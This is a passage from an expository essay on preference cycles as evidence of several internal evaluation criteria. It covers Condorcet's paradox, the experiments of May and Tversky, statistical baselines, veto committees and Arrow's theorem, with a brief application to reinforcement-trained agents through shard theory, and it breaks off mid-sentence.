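# Preference cycles as evidence of several evaluation criteria inside one agent

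## What a preference cycle is and how one is observed

A preference cycle is a set of pairwise choices like this: someone takes A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Psychologists, economists and biologists have looked for such cycles for more than half a century. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reviewed more than twenty studies of people and animals in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Cycles are of interest because they seem to rule out a single fixed score for each option. A chooser who always took the option with the higher score could never produce a cycle. One old suggestion is that the chooser holds several standards of judgement that disagree, and decides between each pair of options by a sort of internal vote.

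An observer watches an agent choose between two options at a time and infers the agent's preferences from those choices. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a person's preferences as answers to a questionnaire with one question for every pair of options. For each pair, the person can prefer the first option, prefer the second, or find them equally desirable. Preferences are complete if every question has an answer, and transitive if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A ranking is a complete, transitive order of the options from best to worst. Osborne and Rubinstein reserve the term "preference relation" for answers that are both complete and transitive, so by this definition a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has no preference relation over those options. The term "preference cycle" therefore describes a pattern in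 choices without specifying what produced it.

### One score per option

Preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive exactly when each option can be given a number so that the option with the higher number is always preferred. Preferences that follow a single score, whatever it measures, are complete because any two numbers can be compared. They are transitive because if x scores at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x scores at least as high as z.

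For the other half, we construct the scores. We start with any option, compare it with the others one at a time, and always keep the worse of the two (either will do if they tie). Transitivity guarantees that the option left at the end is no better than any other, including the ones dropped along the way. We give it a score of 1, together with any options that tie with it. We then remove these, give a 2 to the worst of what remains, and continue until nothing is left. The scores reproduce every answer in the questionnaire.

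In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no option is worst, so the construction cannot start. No other method could find scores either, because A's score would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's, which would make A's score larger than itself.

The scores show only the order of the options (3, 2, 1 will do as well as 500, 2, −17), not how strongly anyone prefers one to another. The theorem concerns the pattern of answers as seen from outside. A transitive chooser behaves *as if* each option had a single number, but the theorem doesn't establish whether anything in the chooser corresponds to that number. Osborne and Rubinstein say explicitly that a person whose preferences fit a score need not consult one.

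### Condorcet's paradox inside one chooser

Suppose now that a chooser has three criteria, where a criterion is one standard inside an agent that ranks or scores the options by itself. Someone choosing a flat might judge space, light and quiet separately. The three options get these scores:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
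| C | 10 | 20 | 29 |
| Ranking, best to worst | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B |

Each column on its own gives a perfectly ordinary ranking. Let the chooser settle each pair by majority rule, taking whichever option more criteria favour, however small the margins:

| Pair | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C | B |
| C or A | A | C | C | C |

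Three criteria that each rank the options consistently have together produced a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the French philosopher and mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785 for voters in an election. Every voter can have a consistent ranking while a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Osborne and Rubinstein use the same three rankings to show how one person's preferences might fail to be transitive.

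Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that a cycle of this sort must involve three different majorities. Here criteria 1 and 3 favor A over B, criteria 1 and 2 favor B over C, and criteria 2 and 3 favor C over A, so each criterion is outvoted once. The result looks less like a contradiction because no single majority holds all three preferences.

Each criterion counts as one vote, however large the difference in scores. C beats A because it leads by 10 points on criterion 2 and by 9 on criterion 3, even though A leads by 22 on criterion 1. If the chooser had instead added up the scores (a weighted sum with equal weights), the totals for A, B and C would have been 62, 60 and 59. No cycle could have arisen, because each option would have been ranked by a single number. Several criteria therefore make a cycle possible, but only under some ways of combining them.

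Election officials can read each voter's ranking from the ballots, but an observer can't directly see the rankings under each of a person's criteria. The observer sees only the last column of the second table and has to infer the rankings from it, though many other things could have produced the same column.

### Counting cycles

In the usual experiment, the researcher picks a set of options, shows the subject every pair, and requires a choice each time, with no answer for "equally good". The researcher then counts the triples of options for which the subject's choices were circular.

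A subject with no preferences who tossed a coin for every pair would still choose in a cycle on about one triple in four. Three pairs with two possible answers each give eight equally likely patterns. Six are rankings, one for each order of the three options, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A report that some animal or program "chose in cycles 20 percent of the time" therefore means little until one compares it with that 25 percent.

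The baseline per triple stays at one in four however many options there are. The chance of getting through a whole set with no cycle at all does not:

| Options | Pairs | Triples | Cyclic triples expected from coin tosses | Chance of no cycle at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | about 12% |
| 9 | 36 | 84 | 21 | about 1 in 189,000 |

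With three options, a subject who answers at random will usually look consistent. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, therefore recommends larger sets of options for a strong test.

The form of the questions shifts the baseline as well. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online with nine holiday packages, each described by city, hotel quality, food quality and price, and all 36 pairs to compare. By April 2018 they had about 1,300 responses, and only 15 percent were free of any violation of transitivity. The median respondent violated it on 6 of the 84 triples, and the average was 9.5. It is tempting to compare this with the 21 in the last row of the table, but the questionnaire let people answer that two packages were equally desirable. That gives 27 patterns per triple, of which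 13 are consistent, so someone ticking boxes at random would violate transitivity on a little over half the triples, about 44 of them. The typical respondent was far more orderly than that, and still not transitive. (One person managed 66 violations. With forced choices among nine options the ceiling is 30, so that person must have made liberal use of the "equal" answer.)

Some of these violations are elicitation artifacts, patterns that result from how a question is presented rather than from what the respondent prefers. On one triple, where a quarter of respondents were intransitive, two of the three packages were the same weekend in Paris at the same price, with the features listed in a different order. Almost everyone said they were indifferent between these two, but many gave different answers when comparing each with the third package.

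Even with the right baseline, it is not obvious what to count. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith, who introduced the count of circular triples, justified it only by its simplicity and convenience. Regenwetter and colleagues show how misleading this count can be. Suppose a chooser compares the whole numbers from 0 to 101 and always prefers the larger, with one exception. If the exception is that 0 beats 2, there is one cyclic triple. If it is that 0 beats 101, there are a hundred, because every number in between forms a cyclic triple with those two. Counting the answers that would have to change to give a perfect ranking rates the two choosers as equally consistent, since each needs one change, but counting triples rates the second as a hundred times worse.

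Researchers commonly test whether cycles occur significantly more often than chance, and report intransitive preferences if they do. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* raises two objections to this test that are hard to answer. First, someone who tossed a coin for every pair would pass as transitive, because their cycle rate would be exactly at chance. Second, the same data can support two incompatible conclusions. Suppose someone chooses between three gambles in pairs over many rounds, and 30 percent of the rounds are circular while 70 percent follow the ranking by expected value. The cycles exceed their chance rate of 25 percent, and the expected-value ranking far exceeds its chance rate of one in eight, so a researcher could report both that preferences are intransitive and that they follow expected value. Comparing the cycle rate with chance can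 help dismiss weak evidence of cycles, but it cannot establish that anyone's preferences are cyclic or transitive.

### Why one pass is not enough

People do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, so researchers describe choices between two options with a choice probability. P(A over B) is the share of repeated trials in which the chooser takes A over B. For a chooser with a fixed cycle and no lapses, P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(C over A) all equal 1.

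Asking about each pair once gives only one answer per pair, which is not enough to estimate these probabilities. Suppose a chooser has a firm ranking of three options but gives the wrong answer on any pair with probability *e*, independently each time. A cycle appears if the chooser errs only on the best-against-worst pair, or on both of the other pairs but not on that one. The total probability is *e*(1 − *e*), or 16 percent when *e* is 20 percent. Choosers with no stable ranking do not produce cycles much more often. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, calculated how often, at most, two random procedures can produce cycles. In one, the chooser compares two gambles by imagining a single outcome from each and taking the gamble with the better outcome. In the other, the chooser has several rankings in mind and picks one at random for each pair.

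| What the chooser does | Chance of a cycle in one pass through three options |
|---|---|
| Follows one ranking, no errors | 0% |
| Follows one ranking, 20% errors | 16% |
| Tosses a coin | 25% |
| Imagines one outcome of each gamble | at most 8/27, about 30% |
| Draws a ranking afresh for each pair | at most 1/3, about 33% |
| Has a fixed cycle, 20% errors | 52% |
| Has a fixed cycle, no errors | 100% |

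A single observed cycle rules out only the top row, and a single observed ranking rules out only the bottom row. Rubinstein and Segal make the second point themselves, arguing that a low number of cycles does not prove that a chooser has transitive preferences and makes occasional mistakes, because procedures not based on a preference relation also produce few cycles.

Repeating the choices helps to identify a cycle. In the 1969 experiment that most later work responds to, the psychologist Amos Tversky gave each participant all ten pairs from five gambles twenty times, with unrelated choices in between so that nobody could simply remember an earlier answer. But repeated choices can still look like a cycle when each one follows a consistent ranking, as Regenwetter and colleagues show with a story about a student who offers his adviser two meeting places at a time. She always picks the one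 nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in three different buildings on three different days. Over thirty offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library twenty times, the library over the coffee shop twenty times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre twenty times. These totals look like a cycle, but they combine three rankings by distance, one for each day, which match the rankings of the three criteria in the running example.

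Those rankings can therefore belong to two different kinds of chooser. If the chooser decides every pair by a majority vote among the rankings, all three choice probabilities are 1. If it uses one ranking at a time, each equally often, all three are 2/3, and its preferences are transitive at every moment. This second chooser reaches the one-in-three limit in the table when it draws a ranking afresh for each pair. A researcher cannot tell the two choosers apart from one pass of data, but with enough repetitions can begin to do so by adding up the three probabilities.

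The absence of a cycle is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how many criteria an agent uses. Osborne and Rubinstein noticed that many of their respondents with transitive choices could have been following a very simple principle, such as looking only at the price, or putting the city first and using food quality to break ties. The first principle uses one criterion and the second uses two. Adding up scores on twenty criteria would also produce no cycles.

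What can we infer about the inside of a person, an animal or a trained model from a preference cycle, or from the lack of one? Some read the cycle as Condorcet's paradox, in which the agent has several criteria and chooses whichever option is better on most of them. The agent may instead have a single evaluator that only compares options in pairs and never scores them individually. Others think there is no stable cycle, only errors around one ranking or alternation between several rankings. The agent's attention may also be limited, so that what it weighs depends on which two options it is comparing. Sometimes, as with the weekend in Paris, the way the questions are asked creates the cycle.

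## The case for several criteria that vote

People who read a preference cycle as an internal vote think that agents often choose whichever of two options is better on more criteria. Someone choosing a flat may not know how many square metres would make up for a noisy street, but they can still choose by counting the criteria on which each flat is better.

Kenneth May's *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) gave this view its first experimental support. May, a mathematician interested in majority decisions, applied Condorcet's paradox about electorates to a single person's choices. He concluded that theories that give each option a score cannot describe many people's preferences even approximately.

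### May's marriage partners

Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, reconstructs the experiment, which was simple and fairly informal. Sixty-two college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. They answered the three pairs at different times, never saw all three candidates together, and could not say that two were equally attractive. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, give the descriptions:

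| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

Intelligence, looks and wealth rank the candidates just as the three criteria ranked the flats, so majority rule predicts A over B, B over C and C over A. Seventeen students (27 percent) had cyclic preferences, all in the predicted direction. Of the other 45, 21 ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent.

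The 27 percent is weak evidence by itself, since 62 students choosing by coin toss would have produced 15 or 16 cycles on average. The direction of the cycles is much stronger evidence. If the choices were random, each cycle would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance that all 17 would go the predicted way would be about 1 in 131,000.

That rules out coin-tossing, but using the same three criteria at random would explain the direction nearly as well as counting them. Suppose a student judged each pair on one criterion, picked at random each time. Each step of the predicted cycle would then have probability 2/3, so the whole cycle would have probability 8/27 and the reverse cycle 1/27. Among 62 such students, we would expect about 18 predicted cycles and two reverse cycles. The actual figures were 17 and none, and such a group would produce no reverse cycles about one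 time in ten. Each student answered each pair only once, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a student counted criteria or kept changing criterion.

May also had a theoretical argument. Nurmi explains in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* that May defined a preference for A over B as a higher probability of choosing A when the options are A and B and the experimental setting is fixed. Under this definition, the pairwise preferences among three options concern three different choice situations, and the first two preferences don't logically imply the third. Only observation can show whether preferences are transitive. May thought transitivity would fail where criteria conflict. He expected such failures well beyond marriage choices, because the baskets of goods in economic theory also differ in many respects.

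Moscati reports that some later economists blamed the cycles on the lack of an "equally attractive" option. A student who had no preference between two candidates still had to name one. This would explain some cycles, but if the students had broken ties at random, they would have produced cycles in both directions.

Nobody knows whether the 17 would have given the same answers a month later. In a study published in 1957, which Moscati also describes, the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the questions two months later. More than 90 percent of the cycles from the first round did not recur. Rose attributed those to carelessness, and the few that did recur to forced choices between crimes that the students had rated almost equal. His result shows that people can produce many cycles without any lasting disposition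 to choose that way. It does not refute May, because Rose's list did not set known criteria against each other as the marriage descriptions did.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce recurring preference cycles. He listed May's experiment among earlier tests that had found no significant violation of transitivity, and he suspected that experimenters would keep missing violations until they had a theory for choosing which options to test. His theory was that people ignore small differences on an important criterion but take large ones into account.

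Tversky illustrated it with an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer treats applicants within three points of each other as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. Three applicants have IQs of 115, 117 and 119 and seven, three and no years of experience, respectively. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, both times on experience. But the first and third are four points apart, so the employer prefers the third to the first. He called this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

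For the main experiment he built five gambles in which the prize falls as the odds improve:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed a gamble's prize as a number and its odds as the black part of a disc. Participants could easily see a 25-cent difference in prize but would struggle to see a difference of one twenty-fourth of the disc. Tversky expected some of them to choose by prize between neighbouring gambles and by odds between gambles far apart.

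Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, in which they answered the four neighbouring pairs and the pair of extremes three times each. Tversky kept those who preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and the better odds in the extreme pair. Eight qualified. They gave their twenty answers to each pair in weekly sessions over five weeks, knowing that they would play one of their chosen gambles for real money at the end of each session. Here are the choice rates for four of the eight, following the chain from a to e and back:

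| Participant | a over b | b over c | c over d | d over e | e over a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 3 | 75% | 80% | 95% | 100% | 75% |
| 6 | 100% | 80% | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 60% | 65% | 60% | 40% | 15% |

Participants 1, 3 and 6 made cyclic choices at rates well above one half. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity (if A is chosen over B, and B over C, at least half the time, then A is chosen over C at least half the time), always in the direction Tversky had predicted. His statistical test rejected it for five of them at the 5 percent level, though later researchers have disputed how much these data prove. One participant described the rule almost perfectly in an interview, saying that he chose the larger payoff when the gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. He didn't think this would make his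 choices intransitive when asked, but he wasn't sure.

Tversky's results show that such cycles depend on the spacing of the options. He gave 36 other students three sets of gambles and applied the same criterion as in the preliminary session. Thirteen met it with the original set, but only six did when he doubled the steps in the odds and eight when he shrank the steps in the prizes. The main experiment does not measure how common the cycles are, because he selected its participants for showing signs of the pattern.

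These gambles differ only in prize and odds, however, and in all ten pairs one gamble has the larger prize while the other has the better odds. An internal vote between these two criteria would therefore always end in a tie, so something other than a count of votes must have decided each choice.

Tversky's second experiment is stronger evidence against a simple vote. Thirty-six undergraduates chose between college applicants described by percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Fifteen passed a preliminary test and received five new profiles, with gaps in ability matched to each student's apparent threshold for noticing a difference. Whichever applicant had the higher ability score had the lower score on both other criteria. Majority rule would favour the less able applicant by two criteria to one in every pair, producing an ordinary ranking with no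 cycles. The students did choose the less able applicant in more than three quarters of their choices between applicants adjacent in ability, but between the most and least able they chose the abler one 43 times out of 45. Cycles made up 30.7 percent of the triples, against 19.9 percent expected under weak stochastic transitivity and 30.2 percent under the threshold rule.

Tversky's results support the idea that people judge options by several criteria, compare them one criterion at a time, and end up in cycles, but not that people choose by counting how many criteria favor each option. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that majority rule and the threshold rule belong to the same family. In both, the chooser takes the difference between two options on each criterion, transforms it, and adds up the results. Majority rule turns every difference into plus one or minus one. The threshold rule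 turns small differences on the main criterion into zero and lets large ones override everything else. Tversky proved that rules of this kind are transitive only under narrow conditions.

### Evidence that people count

If people do count criteria, they must first compare the options criterion by criterion. The psychologists Russo and Dosher tested this in 1983 by recording where people looked while choosing between two options. Someone who forms an overall impression of each option should look through all the features of one before turning to the other, while someone who compares criterion by criterion should look back and forth between the options on the same feature. When the task allowed both methods, people mostly looked back and forth. Even with simple gambles, where working out the value means combining prize and odds, they used the two methods equally often. They also took shortcuts,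 which led about half of them to depart systematically from the choices that expected-utility theory prescribes.

Russo and Dosher described a rule called the "majority of confirming dimensions". As Bockenholt explains, a chooser who follows it records only which option is ahead on each dimension, not by how much. This is majority rule applied to the features of two options. We cannot tell from eye movements alone whether anyone uses this rule, because someone adding up the sizes of the differences would look back and forth in the same way.

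Zhang, Xiao and Hsee (2006), in *The majority rule in individual decision making*, came closer to testing counting itself. In two of their four studies, they varied how people gave their answers and how the information was laid out. People relied more on majority rule when the format made it easy to compare options feature by feature. In the other two studies, they split single features into several, or grouped the features differently, so that a different option appeared to be ahead on most of them, and choices shifted toward that option.

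The flats from the running example show why splitting is a good test. B beats C by two criteria to one, because B has more space and more light while C is quieter. If the estate agent replaces "quiet" with separate scores for traffic, neighbours and aircraft, and C is ahead on all three, C wins by three to two although neither flat has changed. C still beats A and A still beats B, so the cycle disappears and the ranking becomes C, A, B. The split would make no difference to someone who added up scores, as long as the three new scores added up to the old one.

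The same result is a problem for anyone trying to count criteria from the outside. If the number of votes depends on how someone has divided up the description, it isn't a fixed property of the chooser. May's students read about intelligence, looks and wealth because he chose those three headings. Their cycles may show only that they applied a vote to his list, not that they already had three stable criteria.

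### Whether such cycles are reasonable

Defenders of internal voting want to show that a sensible agent could keep a preference cycle, which many people regard as a mistake. The best-known objection is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and ends up with the original option and less money. If this made cycles plainly irrational, we might expect a competent agent to get rid of them.

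Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, recounts an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who imagines choosing between three apartments:

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | brick wall | 30 minutes |

She prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its view and commute. Each time she says that two advantages outweigh one drawback. No fixed weights could make this true all three times, because the changes in each criterion cancel out between leaving A and returning to it. Size, for example, rises by 30 square metres twice and then falls by 60. The weighted changes therefore add up to zero, so the three steps can't all be improvements. The example is convincing only to someone who already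 finds it acceptable to choose by the number of advantages.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit give a reason why one might let criteria vote. Suppose you must choose between two options ranked on twelve dimensions that you consider equally important, and you know only which option is ahead on each. If one is ahead on eleven, it would be hard not to call it better. Yet choosing the option that is ahead on more dimensions can produce a cycle among twelve options. This happens if the options are arranged in a circle and each dimension ranks them clockwise from a different starting point. Every option then beats its clockwise neighbour on eleven of the twelve dimensions.

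They defend such rules mostly on practical grounds. Working out the overall worth of each option separately takes effort, and a quick comparison usually gives the same answer. Tversky had made a similar point about his participants. People who use an approximation assume that nobody has arranged their options to exploit it, and he had designed his gambles to do so. When the options are close in value, the losses are small. In the running example the flats scored 62, 60 and 59 in total, so a chooser who takes C over A gives up three points. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that when an overall evaluation ends in a tie, a vote at least gives a reason to choose one option.

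This defence is limited. They argue that some cyclic choosers are safe from the money pump, but their examples are people whose satisfaction depends on the option they turned down, such as someone betting on a race between two runners. A person who votes among criteria merely to save effort remains exposed. They also end by doubting that preferences themselves are ever cyclic. Perhaps the person's preferences are transitive, but a rough method of choosing sometimes fails to reflect them. On that reading, a cycle is evidence about the method of choosing and leaves open what the person would want after more thought.

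Nurmi goes further and sees no reason why a rational person's preferences must be transitive, since the grounds for preferring A to B may differ from the grounds for preferring B to C. He imagines comparing three universities on publications, teaching and outside impact, which matter about equally. He thinks it natural to prefer, in each pair, the university that is better on most criteria, even though the resulting preferences form a cycle.

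In a 1986 essay, the economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause compared the individual decision-maker to Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls in his breast. Their decision-maker ranks the options separately from each of several points of view. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining several people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions and always produce an overall ranking. Steedman and Krause applied this theorem to the rankings within one person, which means that a divided decision-maker may not have an overall ranking.

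The comparison with an election is weaker than it looks because the reason for counting voters equally doesn't apply to criteria. Giving one voter more say than another would be unfair, but giving quiet less weight than space is unfair to no one. An individual therefore needs some other reason to weight all criteria equally. They might not know the criteria's relative importance, or might want to avoid the effort of working it out.

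### Why the idea reached trained agents

Researchers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning reward some of its behaviour and adjust the system to make that behaviour more likely. They don't write down the standards it will later use to choose. If a cycle in its choices revealed several criteria, they could learn something about those standards without examining the system's internals.

Shard theory gives a reason to expect several criteria inside one agent. Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner set it out in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), mainly to explain how people come to value things. On their account, a reward strengthens whatever processing led to it, which makes that processing more likely to run again in similar situations. A toddler who gets juice after reaching for a cup acquires a tendency to seek juice that is strongest when juice is nearby. Pope and Turner call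 such a tendency a shard. Over many rewards in many situations, a learner would accumulate several shards, and the same reasoning might apply to an artificial network trained on rewards.

According to the theory, shards influence decisions by bidding for and against plans. Different situations activate different shards, and some have more influence than others. The theory doesn't specify a rule for turning the bids into a choice. Majority rule would be an odd one to assume, since it ignores how strong each bid is. Adding up the bids seems closer to the bidding metaphor, but with fixed strengths that would amount to a weighted sum, which could never produce a cycle.

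But shard theory doesn't treat the strengths as fixed. Suppose a chooser adds up the scores for the three flats, and seeing C beside A makes quiet count double. C then beats A by 88 to 82. In the other two comparisons quiet counts as usual, so A beats B by 62 to 60 and B beats C by 60 to 59. These choices form a cycle even though the criteria don't vote. Shard theory is therefore compatible with both cycles and no cycles, and a cycle in a trained agent would not confirm it.

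### From a cycle back to the criteria

Cycles are the most persuasive evidence of voting criteria when an observer can predict them. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A almost every time, over many repetitions and however the observer words the question. Suppose also that each choice goes to the option that is ahead on most of a few plausible criteria, and that the cycle reverses when the observer rearranges the options' features to reverse the majorities. A fixed score for each option could not produce this pattern but a vote would, so the observer concludes that the agent has several criteria and lets them vote.

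The conclusion requires that the cycles are stable and that nothing else produces them. May's experiment could not establish stability because each student answered only once. Tversky's participants answered over five weeks, which is far better evidence of stability, but there were only eight of them, and they were selected for the purpose.

The premise that nothing else produces cycles is harder to defend, because the literature in favour of several criteria already contains exceptions to it. Tversky's applicant experiment produced cycles where a vote would have given a ranking. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a gambler who doesn't even need a second criterion. He cares only about money, but he compares what he wins with what the other gamble would have paid. Three equally likely events decide the payoffs:

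| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

A pays $100 more than B in two of the three events and $200 less in the third. If two chances of being $100 ahead please the agent more than one chance of being $200 behind upsets him, he takes A over B. For the same reason, he takes B over C and C over A.

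## Which ways of combining criteria produce cycles

An agent can have any number of criteria, however much they conflict, and still never choose in a cycle. Whether its choices form a cycle depends on how it turns its scores on those criteria into a choice.

### Why a fixed weighted sum never produces a cycle

Suppose an agent scores every option on *n* criteria and gives each criterion a fixed weight. If s₁(A) is A's score on criterion 1 and w₁ is that criterion's weight, the agent's total for A is

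V(A) = w₁s₁(A) + w₂s₂(A) + … + wₙsₙ(A)

and the agent takes whichever option has the higher total. Each option then has a single score, so a cycle would again require A's score to exceed itself. The number of criteria makes no difference, and neither does the sharpness of their conflict, because the agent has already turned all the disagreement into totals before it compares anything.

Equal weights put the three flats in the order A, B, C. Other weights may change the order, but they cannot produce a cycle. If the weight on quiet is *w* and the weights on space and light stay at 1, the totals for A, B and C are 42 + 20*w*, 50 + 10*w* and 30 + 29*w*. The agent prefers A to B if *w* is above 0.8, B to C if *w* is below about 1.05, and C to A if *w* is above about 1.33. The agent cannot hold all three preferences at once, because no value of *w* is both below 1.05 and above 1.33.

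The agent can still produce the cycle if *w* changes between comparisons. In the shard-theory example, the weight on quiet doubled whenever the agent compared C with A, though any increase of more than a third would have been enough. This kind of cycle recurs every time someone repeats the questions. The weight may instead drift from day to day, as in the student's choice of meeting place. Answers collected on different days can then form a cycle even though the agent has an ordinary ranking on each day.

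### Priority, with and without a threshold

Other rules treat the same three flats quite differently:

| Rule | How the agent chooses between two options | Can it produce cycles? | Result for the flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Takes the higher total | No | A, B, C with equal weights |
| Strict priority | Uses the most important criterion, and the next one only to break a tie | No | A, B, C if space comes first |
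| Unanimity | Prefers an option only if every criterion favours it | No, but it leaves gaps | No preferences |
| Majority rule | Takes the option that more criteria favour | Yes | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Priority with a threshold | As strict priority, but treats small differences as ties | Yes | A ranking |
| Additive differences | Transforms the difference on each criterion and adds the results | Yes, unless the transformations have a special form | Depends on the transformation |

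Strict priority works like alphabetical order, so it never produces a cycle. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then on the most important criterion where the three don't all tie, A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. Because they don't all tie, A scores higher than C, and the agent prefers A to C. When no two options tie on the most important criterion, the other criteria never affect a choice. An agent that put space first, for example, would choose among these flats by space alone.

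Cycles become possible when an agent treats small differences on a criterion as ties, because several small differences can add up to a large one. In Tversky's example, an employer's choices formed a cycle for this reason, because the employer ignored small gaps in IQ.

The threshold rule can produce a cycle among three options only if the back-up criterion ranks them in exactly the reverse order of the main one. No two of the flats' rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) are the reverse of each other, so the threshold rule gives an ordinary ranking whichever criterion comes first. Under majority rule, if two of the three criteria rank the options in opposite orders, they cancel in every vote and the third criterion decides, which also gives an ordinary ranking. Barring ties, then, no three options scored on three criteria can produce a cycle under both rules.

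### Committees with a veto

An agent might instead switch options only when every criterion favours the switch. Its preferences could never form a cycle, because each criterion's score would have to rise with every switch and yet end where it started. But it would often have no preference between two options. None of the flats scores higher than another on all three criteria, so the agent would keep whichever flat it already had.

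*Why Subagents?*, an essay by the agent theorist John Wentworth, proposes this kind of committee as a general model. Each member, which he calls a subagent, has its own consistent score and a veto. Nobody can lead the committee through a series of trades back to where it started and charge it at every step, but no single score describes its preferences. Wentworth argues that such a committee could represent any system that has gaps in its preferences but can't be exploited.

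He later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, the members are two people, John and David, who share a pizza. From time to time someone offers them a different one, and either can refuse. The essay gives their scores, to which the last column adds the totals:

| Topping | David | John | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 |
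| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |

John refuses to move from mushroom to anchovy, and David refuses to move from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Both can gain if each sometimes gives up his veto. They choose the two probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, and the only change is that pepperoni sometimes replaces mushroom. When both give up their vetoes, the committee has a complete ranking, which here is also the order of the totals. The essay concludes that committees with such gaps in their rankings have a reason to become agents with a single score.

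The argument has weak points, several of which are acknowledged in the essay. It assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The essay is offered as an intuitive sketch, not a rigorous proof. However, neither version of the argument leads to cycles. Before the contract the committee has gaps in its preferences, and afterwards it may be indistinguishable from an agent with one criterion.

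A veto agent can still produce cycles if an experimenter requires it to choose from every pair. If the agent tosses a coin whenever it has no preference, its choices among the three flats will form a cycle a quarter of the time, but the coin tosses cause those cycles.

### From majorities to unanimity

Majority rule and unanimity are two cases of a more general rule, under which an option needs the support of at least *q* of the *n* criteria. Each criterion has an ordinary ranking, so it must withhold its support at least once on the way round a cycle. At most *n* − *q* criteria can do so at any one step. A cycle of *k* options therefore requires

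*k*(*n* − *q*) ≥ *n*

If agreement between two of three criteria is enough to rank one option above another, a cycle needs at least three options. If eleven of twelve must agree, it needs at least twelve, as in Bar-Hillel and Margalit's circle of options. If all must agree, no criterion can be outvoted, so no number of options is enough. Raising the required majority makes cycles harder to produce but leaves more pairs undecided.

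A veto that applies only to large differences has a similar effect. *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, by Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, describes such a veto in ELECTRE, a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria. Suppose the agent choosing a flat prefers the one that wins on most criteria, unless that flat is more than 20 points behind on some criterion. C is 22 points behind A on space, so the agent no longer prefers C to A. It still prefers A to B and B to C, but it prefers neither A nor C to the other, so there is no cycle. If the limit were 25 points, the cycle would remain.

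Could some cleverer vote avoid both gaps and cycles? Arrow's theorem shows how little room there is. Applied to criteria, it concerns rules that meet four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of the criteria's rankings.
- It always gives a complete, transitive ranking.
- It prefers A to B whenever every criterion does.
- Its verdict on two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

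Arrow proved that, with three or more options and a finite number of criteria, any such rule makes one criterion a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Under strict priority, the dictator is the most important criterion. Unanimity leaves the ranking incomplete, and majority rule can violate transitivity. A weighted sum avoids having a dictator because it uses the sizes of the differences, which the last condition forbids. That condition makes sense when only ballots are available, but it is much less compelling for a single agent that may know how much quieter one flat is than another. Bouyssou and colleagues warn against applying results about voters to criteria without checking that the conditions still make sense.

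### Tversky's additive-difference theorem

The size of a difference prevents cycles only if the agent uses it in the right way. Tversky's additive-difference model is the general form of the rules that transform each difference and add up the results. The agent prefers A to B if

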